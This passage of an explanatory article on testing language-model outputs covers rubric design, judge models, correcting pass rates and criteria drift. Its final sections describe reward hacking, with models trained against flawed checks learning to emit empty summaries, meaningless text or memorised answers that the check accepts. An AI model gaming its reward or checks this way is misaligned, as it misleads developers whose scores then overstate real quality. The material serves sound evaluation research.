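Dixit and Hosseini tested one fault more directly by splitting criteria that contained several requirements. Suppose a 4-point criterion requires "the repair cost or the bus route", and Summary A includes only the cost. A scores 4 points, but only 2 if the tester splits the criterion into two 2-point criteria. If the criterion instead requires "the repair cost and the bus route", A scores 0 before the split and 2 after it.

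The scores changed as expected. In conversations with "at least one of" criteria, splitting those criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the models used. In conversations with "all of" criteria, splitting raised scores by about 19 points. Over the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds lowered the six models' scores by at most 3 points and didn't change their ranking.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting a combined criterion into separate ones, but acknowledge that its writer may have meant the original wording. If either of two treatments would be fine, a doctor is right to write "recommends at least one of the following" as a single criterion. Splitting it would penalize a good answer for not recommending both.

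### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

A rubric can avoid all the faults in its individual criteria and still leave open which of two answers is better. Pan and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to get to a campus. Answer A describes walking and taking the bus, and says that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Each meets two of the four criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
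|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin with the second. If the rubric gives no weights, it allows either weighting and so doesn't determine the winner. The same problem arises with summaries A and B if the four criteria are the cost, the length of the closure, the bus route and the effect on shops, because an accountant's weights would favor A and a passenger's would favor B.

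Pan and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Write A<sub>k</sub> and B<sub>k</sub> for the two answers' marks on criterion k, and w<sub>k</sub> for its weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The difference between the scores is:

gap(w) = Σ w<sub>k</sub> × (A<sub>k</sub> − B<sub>k</sub>)

- If gap(w) > 0 for every allowed weighting, the rubric supports a verdict for A.
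- If gap(w) < 0 for every allowed weighting, it supports a verdict for B.
- Otherwise, it doesn't support a verdict for either.

In the campus example, the gap is +0.40 with the first weighting and −0.40 with the second, so the comparison is undecided. If the rubric allows any weights above zero, an answer wins only if it does at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

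### Judges that pick a winner anyway

To test whether judges stay within this limit, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion, with five yes-or-no criteria. In the main test, the judges received the exact result for each criterion, so they didn't have to read the answers. A rule forbade them to weigh criteria against each other or count which answer had won more of them. When each answer did better on at least one criterion, the judge was supposed to call the comparison undecided.

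The first six judges were open models that answered without writing out intermediate reasoning steps. All six were right every time when one answer was at least as good as the other on everything or the two were equal. But they picked winners in many of the undecided comparisons. The table also includes tests in which some judges used reasoning or had to read the answers themselves.

| Judge | What it had to do | Winners picked in undecided comparisons |
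|---|---|---|
| Six open models without reasoning | Apply the rule to exact results | 9% to 81% of 1,345, depending on the model |
| Three open models with reasoning | Apply the rule to exact results | 2 of 9,720 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | Read the answers and apply the rule | 84 of 400 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning | Read the answers and apply the rule | 0 of 400 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning | Read the answers, with no rule for conflicts | 176 of 400 |

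The six models without reasoning reversed some of their choices when the answers swapped places. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same answer in both orders, it always picked the one that had won more criteria, even though the rule had banned that method. Counting criteria is a reasonable way to resolve a conflict, but it gives every criterion equal weight, and nobody had decided that they were equally important.

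Reasoning almost eliminated the violations when the rule was explicit, but it couldn't supply a missing rule. Without one, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 44% of the undecided comparisons, and in 119 of those 176 cases it stated no assumption that would justify the choice. The output format changed along with the instructions, which may account for part of the difference. This is still a practical problem because most rubrics have no rule for conflicting criteria, and a tester can't tell from a confident verdict that the judge chose without one.

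A strong judge with a clear rule can also go wrong earlier, when it marks the answers. The researchers took 23 pairs of real chatbot answers where four people all agreed that each answer was better in some way. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts. It had applied the rule correctly to its own marks, but those marks didn't show the conflict that all four people had seen.

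A safer design has the judge mark only the individual criteria and leaves the comparison to a short program that can return "undecided". A tester who needs a winner more often can narrow the range of allowed weights and record that decision. With four criteria and weights between 0.20 and 0.40, an answer that wins three criteria and loses one wins overall, because the three together weigh at least 0.60, while a two-to-two split stays undecided.

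Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 comparisons that people had already judged. Without limits on the weights, the rule decided 78.0% of them and contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of the cases it could be tested on. Adding the limits let the rule decide another 756 comparisons, but 3.9% of those decisions contradicted the person's choice.

The result depends much more on whose marks the program uses. In another set of comparisons, people marked each answer on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also chose an overall favorite. The program contradicted a person's choice in 16 of 2,707 cases when it used that person's own marks, and in 780 when it used the average marks of three other people who had read the same answers.

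## Testing the check against human verdicts

Pan and colleagues knew how often their program's verdicts differed from people's because people had already judged the same answers. A tester can evaluate any check this way, whether it is a line of code, a similarity score or a judge model. People grade a sample of outputs, and the tester runs the check on the same sample and compares the verdicts.

The check is now the classifier under test. It sorts outputs into "pass" and "fail", and the human verdicts are the labels. Suppose an editor reads 200 summaries and finds 160 good and 40 bad:

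| | Check: pass | Check: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Editor: good (160 summaries) | 144 | 16 false rejections |
| Editor: bad (40 summaries) | 8 false acceptances | 32 |

The check passes 90% of the good summaries (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of the bad ones (its specificity). It agrees with the editor on 176 of the 200 summaries, or 88%, but a check that passed every summary would agree on 80%.

*Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) therefore recommends measuring the two rates separately, on graded outputs that the tester has held back. If someone adjusts a judge's instructions until the judge matches 50 human verdicts, it will probably match those 50 better than the next 50.

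Anthropic recommends starting with a quicker test by writing one correct output for each task and confirming that it passes. For the bridge item, Summaries A and B should pass and Summary C should fail. The word-overlap scores would have failed this test within seconds.

### Recovering the true pass rate

Now suppose the check grades 10,000 new summaries that nobody has read, and 80% of them are good. It passes 90% of the 8,000 good ones and 20% of the 2,000 bad ones, which makes 7,200 + 400 = 7,600. It reports a pass rate of 76%, although the true rate is 80%. In general:

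reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

The error isn't always in the same direction. With the same check, the reported rate changes like this:

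| True pass rate | 20% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported pass rate | 34% | 55% | 67% | 76% | 87% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains why. False acceptances raise the scores of weak models, which produce many bad outputs, and false rejections lower the scores of strong models, which produce mostly good ones. For this check, the two kinds of error cancel out when two-thirds of the outputs are actually good. Differences between models also shrink, because each 10 points of real improvement add only 7 points to the reported rate.

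### How many outputs people need to grade

The correction depends on two rates that the tester has estimated from a sample, so the result has a margin of error. Suppose the editor's 200 verdicts are the only human ones, and the check has graded so many other summaries that chance hardly affects its reported rate. There are then at least three ways to estimate the true rate of 80%, with these approximate 95% margins:

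| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Ignore the check and use the editor's 200 verdicts | ±5.5 points |
| Correct the check's reported rate with the formula | ±6.4 points |
| Combine the editor's verdicts with the check's | ±4.2 points |

The corrected rate is less precise than the rate from the editor's verdicts alone. The formula uses those verdicts only to estimate how often the check is wrong, and this check is wrong too often for the corrected rate to be more precise. With a check that judged 97% of both good and bad summaries correctly, the margin would fall to about 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when their corrected estimate beats human grading alone, which depends on the check's two error rates and the true pass rate.

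The third method is called PPI++, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives it in this form:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (check's pass rate on everything − check's pass rate on the sample)

The tester chooses the weight λ that makes the margin as small as possible, which is about 0.6 in this example. If the check passed 76% of the sample but 79% of all the summaries, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate rises from 80% to 80% + 0.6 × (79% − 76%) = 81.8%.

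PPI++ starts from the human pass rate for one model, so testing another model requires new human verdicts. The older formula can reuse the check's sensitivity and specificity for many models, but only if they are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this the judge-invariance assumption.

### When the correction makes things worse

Judge invariance often seems doubtful. Suppose the old summarizer mostly got numbers wrong, and the check caught most of those mistakes. A new summarizer gets its numbers right but invents causes, such as "Mill Bridge will close because shop owners fear losing customers", and the check passes 60% of its bad summaries instead of 20%. If 80% of its summaries are good and the check still passes 90% of those, it reports 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. The formula, still using the old rates, corrects this to 91%, which is further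 from the true 80% than the uncorrected figure.

Few testers can rule this out, since they would have to grade outputs from the new model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the points in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs that already had labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers acknowledge that their correction assumes both rates hold across all the pairs.

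The specificity in that study rests on 94 pairs, of which GPT-5.4 got three wrong. When similar pairs are rare, a few human verdicts can therefore change the corrected share substantially. For example, if GPT-5.4 had labeled 5% of a group of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be about 2.2%. With one more mistake among the 94, the corrected share would be 0.9%, and with one fewer, it would be 3.4%.

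The formula also becomes unstable when the check is weak. If a check passes 60% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If it passes good and bad outputs equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that monitored agents carrying out transactions and caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. The paper argues that when such a judge reports almost no failures, we can't infer how many there are. The formula can't help, because a judge may catch some kinds of failure reliably and others never. If the agents mostly fail in a way the judge never catches, it can report few failures even when there are many.

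The judge can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied the effect of replacing a judge model with a newer version while keeping the standard the same. The effect differed in size and even direction between proposal-style texts and code reviews, so a tester can't add a fixed allowance for a new version. Switching to a different family of models was at least as disruptive.

To tell whether the judge or the product has changed, a tester can keep a set of old outputs and have the current judge grade them again. These outputs haven't changed, so any consistent change in their scores comes from the judge. The judge's instructions need the same care as its model, because changing either one can change the judge. To create a realistic example of an unannounced change, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model but told it to be stricter and choose the lower score whenever it was undecided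 between two.

### Choosing checks by people's grades

Human verdicts can also help to choose the checks. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SPADE* that developers reveal their requirements when they edit a prompt. In their example, a developer wants a model to write notes recommending films. One version of the prompt asks for a concise note, and the next adds a limit of 100 words. A later version forbids any mention of the user's race or other sensitive attributes. Each edit probably responds to a bad output, and each suggests a check.

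SPADE, their system, works in two stages:

1. GPT-4 reads each edit, describes what it implies about a good output, and writes candidate checks in Python, some of which call a judge model.
2. A program selects a small set of checks that together catch most of the bad outputs in a graded sample, without wrongly failing too many good ones.

The second stage is needed because a few edits can produce more than 50 candidate checks, many of them redundant or vague. The program has to consider the checks together, since ten checks that each reject a few good outputs may reject many in total. It also must not discard a useful check just because the sample is small. If every graded note is under 200 words, a 200-word limit rejects none of them and looks useless. SPADE keeps such a check unless another one catches the same failures.

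The researchers tested SPADE on nine sets of prompts and outputs from real applications, each with about 75 graded examples. It selected 14% fewer checks than simpler methods that ignored how checks interact, and its rate of false rejections was 21% lower.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a successor to SPADE that, unlike SPADE, asks the developer which criteria matter. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt, and the developer edits them, adds others, and decides whether code or a judge model should check each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks per criterion. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the candidate that best matches these grades, then shows how well the final set of checks matches the grades.

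The researchers compared SPADE and EvalGen on two tasks: extracting information from doctor-patient conversations without revealing anyone's identity, and writing product descriptions. SPADE received grades for all the outputs, while EvalGen received grades for only 16 per task.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks selected | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
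| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with about half as many checks. One of SPADE's checks on product descriptions searched for phrases like "never order", while EvalGen had a judge model check whether the whole description was positive. But the research team both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, which may have helped EvalGen.

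Neither set of checks was good enough to trust without correction. On the medical task, 68% of the outputs were good, but checks with these error rates would pass about 83%. On the product task, 51% were good, but EvalGen's checks would pass about 44%. The models involved, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now very old. Current models would presumably write better checks, but they would still need someone to say which outputs are good.

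### Criteria drift

To find out how people do this, Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners think aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had experience building products with language models. The suggested task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without listing hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift and observed two kinds, each in five of the nine participants:

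- **New criteria.** People saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of and wanted a rule against it.
- **New meanings for old criteria.** Two participants began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both decided that it was enough if most of them were.

Hashtags caused a subtler problem. All the participants wanted to keep them out of the answers, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out completely and another wanted it listed without the # sign. Both got the same check, which searched for the # character. It matched the second person's grades but not the first's, and more grading would not have fixed this, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading of the criterion. A third participant, who was also unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

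Drift also distorts the count of a check's errors. Suppose the transit agency's editor starts with the rule that a summary must say where buses will go. After 30 summaries, she realizes that passengers also need to know when the detour starts. If ten of the summaries she has already passed lack the date, a check that correctly requires it will seem to reject ten good outputs. She should regrade the earlier summaries before blaming the check. One participant instead gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

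Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot settle the criteria completely before they have judged outputs. The spam filter was easy to test partly because someone fixed the right answer before the model ran, and that condition doesn't hold here. They also doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to what this particular model did. A new model or prompt could start the process again. They compare the process to a court, where new cases keep coming up that the existing rules don't settle.

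The study had nine people working for under an hour, which is enough to show that criteria drift but not enough to show that they never settle. Teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work, but they eventually settle on one and finish grading. The study is more convincing as an argument against freezing the criteria too early.

This matters for a practical dispute about when to write checks. Anthropic favors writing them before building a feature, partly because two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of what should happen in unusual cases. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail. They recommend reading at least 100 outputs, writing notes on what is wrong, grouping the notes, and then writing checks for the failures that actually occur. (Shreya Shankar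 led the EvalGen study, so this advice isn't independent of it.)

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Husain and Shankar make an exception for rules that someone already knows, such as never mentioning competitors, and Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. The agency can write its rule about the replacement route on the first day, but it would probably discover the rule about the start date only by reading summaries.

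### Better criteria or criteria that fit the sample

A person who changes a criterion after seeing outputs may have understood the requirement better, or may just be describing the outputs they saw. If the first ten summaries an editor reads all give the repair cost, she might add "gives the cost" to her list and then reject Summary B, which she would have accepted the day before.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts, ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for nutrition and math teaching twice, first after reading only the prompt and then after seeing an output. The criteria drifted, as in the EvalGen study. They also converged, because all three groups wrote criteria about features of the output once they had seen it. The researchers warn that relying on language models alone to write criteria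 could reinforce an output's errors and produce criteria that fit a flawed response.

Their results also suggest that some criteria can be written before anyone sees an output. Experts often wrote criteria based on facts about their field as soon as they read the prompt. After seeing the output, experts reacted to its errors and ordinary users reacted to its gaps, but the language models did neither. Someone can notice that a diet plan ignores a patient's kidney disease only if they know the plan should have mentioned the disease.

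*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern and recommends showing people varied examples so that their criteria don't become too specific. In the study, 15 practitioners each refined criteria for a judge model on six tasks. When they disagreed with the judge, some switched to another judge model instead of changing the criteria, and others changed their own verdicts.

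A human grader may reasonably change a verdict after seeing the check's, since the check may have exposed a real mistake. But the change raises agreement without improving the check. For a fair test, the grader should judge new outputs without seeing the check's verdicts. It also helps if those outputs come from a different model. If a new criterion keeps rejecting outputs that the grader likes, it probably described the old sample rather than the requirement.

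People's standards can also shift over longer periods. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers rated research ideas in two waves, and their standards changed in between. This makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved or its judges have become more generous. The study corrected for this by repeating some ideas in both waves. If a person's ratings of the repeated ideas rose by half a point, the correction subtracted half a point from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas.

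### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All of this assumes that each output has a right verdict, even if people take a while to find it. Lee and colleagues say that their method treats human disagreement as absent or already resolved. But an editor could reasonably say that Summary B is not "complete", because it leaves out the length of the closure, or that it is, because it has everything a bus passenger needs that morning.

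*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases where more than one verdict is reasonable. Most rating tasks make people pick one verdict anyway, which is called forced choice. The alternative is to let them mark every verdict they would accept. The researchers call these verdicts a response set.

The choice can change which judge looks best. Suppose people grade 100 summaries and, when forced to choose pass or fail, fail the borderline ones to be safe.

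| Summaries | Verdicts people would accept | People's forced choice | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clearly good | pass | pass | passes all | passes all |
| 30 borderline | pass or fail | fail | passes all | fails all |
| 20 clearly bad | fail | fail | fails all | passes 10, fails 10 |

Judge Y matches the human graders' forced choices on 90 summaries and Judge X on only 70, so a tester using forced choice would pick Y. But X never gives a verdict that people would find unreasonable, while Y passes ten summaries that are clearly bad. Y scores higher only because it tends to decide borderline cases the same way the human graders do.

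Guerdan and colleagues tested this with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. They measured how well each judge did its intended job, either filtering out bad outputs or estimating how common some quality was. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected using response sets (34% in an early version of the paper). In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a forced-choice measure of how well they rated the fluency of summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

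The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on a simulation. The existing collections contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted another. When they assumed this was rare, one measure based on forced choices did almost as well, provided it compared the full spread of people's answers and not just the majority's. The size of the problem in practice therefore depends on how many cases are borderline, and a tester can learn that only by asking people whether they would accept more than one answer.

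Asking needn't take much work. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked nearly as well as having response sets for every item. Telling people what to do in doubtful cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe", takes even less work and is the researchers' first recommendation.

Indeterminacy also affects the corrected pass rate. In the example above, the true rate is 50% if borderline summaries count as failures and 80% if they count as passes. The rate the formula recovers depends on how the human graders tend to score those summaries, even if it is reported to a decimal place or with a narrow margin of error.

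### Would two experts agree?

To avoid these problems, Anthropic suggests using tasks on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. If they wouldn't, the task or its criteria need more work.

To apply this, two editors can grade the same 100 summaries without talking to each other. Suppose they both pass 70, both fail 10, and disagree about 20, with each editor passing 80 in total. They agree on 80%, but two people who passed 80% of summaries at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

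kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

That is low enough that they should discuss the 20 disagreements before anyone builds a check on their verdicts. Some will be slips, and others will show that they understood "complete" differently. Even people who know a project well can be inconsistent, as when software maintainers accepted only 68% of patches already merged into their own projects.

To avoid disagreement between graders, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator", who listens to others but has the final say. For a mental health chatbot, this could be a psychologist. They reserve multiple graders for larger organizations or products that serve different cultures. One expert is faster, and somebody has to decide what the criteria leave open, but one expert's verdicts are no evidence of whether anyone else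 would agree. A check could match them perfectly and still reflect one psychologist's unusual views about what a distressed person needs to hear. Having a second expert grade even 50 outputs would reveal this with little extra work, and the first could still have the final say.

A weakness of the two-expert standard is that the easiest way to reach agreement is to replace the requirement with a simpler one. Two editors who disagree about whether a summary is "easy to follow at a bus stop" will agree about whether it has at most 20 words. Their kappa would rise to nearly 1, but a confusing 15-word summary would pass.

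When an accountant and a bus passenger disagree about Summary B, the standard still works if the tester first says who the summary is for. Two experts who know it is for bus passengers can probably agree that B is acceptable and A isn't. The standard stops working when the requirement is one person's taste. If someone asks a chatbot to make a wedding speech "sound more like me", two professional speechwriters might agree on whether the result does and still be wrong.

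In that case, the person who asked is the only expert. The closest thing to a second opinion is asking them again a week later, without reminding them of their first answer. They may well change their mind, since the judges in the 1961 study of article summaries matched their own earlier selections only 55% of the time. A check that agreed with such a person on 55% of selections would match them as often as they match themselves, and more work on the check probably wouldn't raise that figure much.

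## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check

A check that agrees with people on 97% of a model's existing outputs may agree with them less often once the model is trained to pass it. Training shifts the model's outputs toward whatever scores high, including any bad outputs the check wrongly accepts.

A classifier has little room to exploit such errors. A spam filter can return only two answers, so it has to match the stored labels to score well. It may learn a labeler's mistakes, but it has no third answer that could pass the equality test. A summarizer can return any text, including text the check's author didn't anticipate, such as "Mill Bridge is in the news", which passed all six code checks. A text like that might not appear in a sample of 200 summaries, but a model in training may make millions of attempts, and the check will reward that text whenever it appears.

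Training a model to pass a check can lead to what researchers call reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a model raising the reward it trains on while the true objective falls.

### Verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a number called a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes that number, for example by comparing a math answer with a stored one or by running tests on code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in these checks. One common version of the training works like this:

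1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. A program works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average: advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two answers out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that pass each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six that fail each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

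Another model can score the answers instead of a program. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a program wherever the task allows, partly because programs are harder to exploit than a learned approximation of people's preferences.

### How a 2% error grows

Suppose a developer rewards a summarizer for passing the six code checks. At first, 98% of its outputs are real attempts at a summary. Of these, 30% are good and pass, and the rest are bad and fail. The other 2% of outputs are empty summaries like "Mill Bridge is in the news", which always pass.

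To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of output by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After one round, real attempts count for 98 × 0.3 = 29.4 and empty summaries for 2 × 1 = 2, so empty summaries make up 2/31.4, or about 6%, of outputs.

| Rounds of training | Empty summaries | Outputs that pass | Good summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
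| 0 | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| 1 | 6% | 34% | 28% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% | 24% |
| 3 | 43% | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 72% | 80% | 9% |
| 5 | 89% | 93% | 3% |

A developer watching only the pass rate would think training was going very well. At the start, the check passed all of this model's good summaries and only 3% of its bad ones. After five rounds, it passes 92% of the bad ones, although the check's code hasn't changed.

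Empty summaries take over because they pass the check more often than real attempts do. If 95% of real attempts had passed, empty summaries would make up only 2.6% of outputs after five rounds. Actual training also improves the real attempts, which this example leaves out, so the outcome depends on whether they improve faster than empty summaries spread.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of training on a flawed check by altering a check for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any answer with a particular feature. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with the correct check. With one flaw it ended at 0.6%, and with another it stalled at 64.3%. The model never exploited a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward the feature earned.

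### Correct answers that earn nothing

False rejections cause a different problem, because training makes the rejected correct answers less likely. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question about how many council members voted, and two are correct: "9" and "nine members". If the check accepts only "9", that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while "nine members" gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers.

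If "nine members" had been the only correct answer, all eight would have received 0 and the model would have learned nothing. This matters most for hard questions, where correct answers are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a check without stored answers that rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Some of this is harmless, since a model can learn to write "9". But the model can learn which form the check accepts only if the check accepts at least one of its correct answers.

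### Rules and models as rewards

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared these two kinds of error in training. The answers that rule-based math checks accepted were almost always correct, but the checks also rejected 14% of correct answers on average. The researchers therefore tried a hybrid, in which a small judge model rechecks every answer the rules reject.

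They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each check and tested it on six sets of math problems. The table gives the average score at each run's best point.

| Check used as the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same judge after extra training in checking answers | 55.6 |

The extra training had made the judge better at grading a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted. It recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it worked less well as a training reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the answers got worse, according to grades from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a more dependable grader. The model had learned to submit meaningless text that the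 judge accepted.

The off-the-shelf judge also accepted meaningless answers in a separate test, but the model didn't exploit this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect the model wasn't strong enough to do so. If they are right, a judge that works well for training one model may fail with a stronger one.

A third judge, which gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, stayed very close to GPT-4o's scores throughout. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of judge because written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to sway the verdict. But in Pan and colleagues' experiments, reasoning made judges much better at following an explicit rule. Huang and colleagues trained only with small judges, so it isn't clear how far their advice applies to leading models.

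Chance also affects the outcome. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs against the same pass-or-fail judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Models can exploit rule-based checks too. On a set of logic puzzles, the check covered only the predicted answers for individual cases, and some models learned to list those answers instead of finding the general rule. One did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

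### When a noisy check is good enough

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that errors in a check often only slow training down. Their main quantity is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is also the denominator of the formula for correcting a pass rate. For the check that passed 90% of good summaries and failed 80% of bad ones, J is 0.7. If p is the share of bad outputs, their model of training gives

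rate of change of p = −η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ

where η sets the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so its sign decides the direction. When J is above zero, bad outputs gradually disappear. When it is zero, nothing improves, and when it is negative, bad outputs take over. The researchers added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and it improved or got worse on either side of J = 0, as predicted.

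Other experiments support the claim that models can tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that a model's score on a set of math problems rose from 5% to 72% even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76%.

But J was 0.97 at the start of the empty-summary example, and training still failed. The formula assumes that every bad output has the same chance of passing, so no kind of bad output gains an advantage. In the example, empty summaries always passed and other bad summaries never did. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that whether the model can learn to trigger the check's errors matters more than how common those errors are.

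A noisy check can therefore still train a useful model under certain conditions:

- The errors don't favor any kind of bad output that the model can learn to produce.
- The check accepts good outputs more often than bad ones.
- The model already gets some answers right, so there is something to reward.
- There is enough time to make up for slower learning.

Even then, the result depends on the model. Another model in the reversed-rewards study collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards. With a fixed amount of training, noise can also lower the final score. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

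Real false acceptances can also do little harm. In one coding study in the review, weak tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks have no stored answer or test suite, so developers use a judge model's rubric score as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

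In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Whenever the training judge credited the model with meeting a criterion it had not met at the previous checkpoint, the researchers checked whether all three graders rejected that credit.

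| Training judge | Subject | New credit that all three graders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The effect also appeared on HealthBench, where the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

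Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36%), credited things the answer only implied (35%), or accepted something related but not specific enough (29%). On the bridge rubric, a judge might accept "travel will be affected" as telling passengers how their route will change.

The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training with a weak judge, without using the three graders. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. When that probability stopped rising relative to the probability with the rubric, real improvement had usually stopped too. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't show when to stop.

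Strong judges preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics gave points mostly for including things and never deducted any, so adding another claim could earn credit and probably carried little risk.

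This comparison relies on models' preferences, and strong judges can be wrong too. But it is a good reason to evaluate a trained model with something other than the rubric used to train it.

### How often current agents cheat

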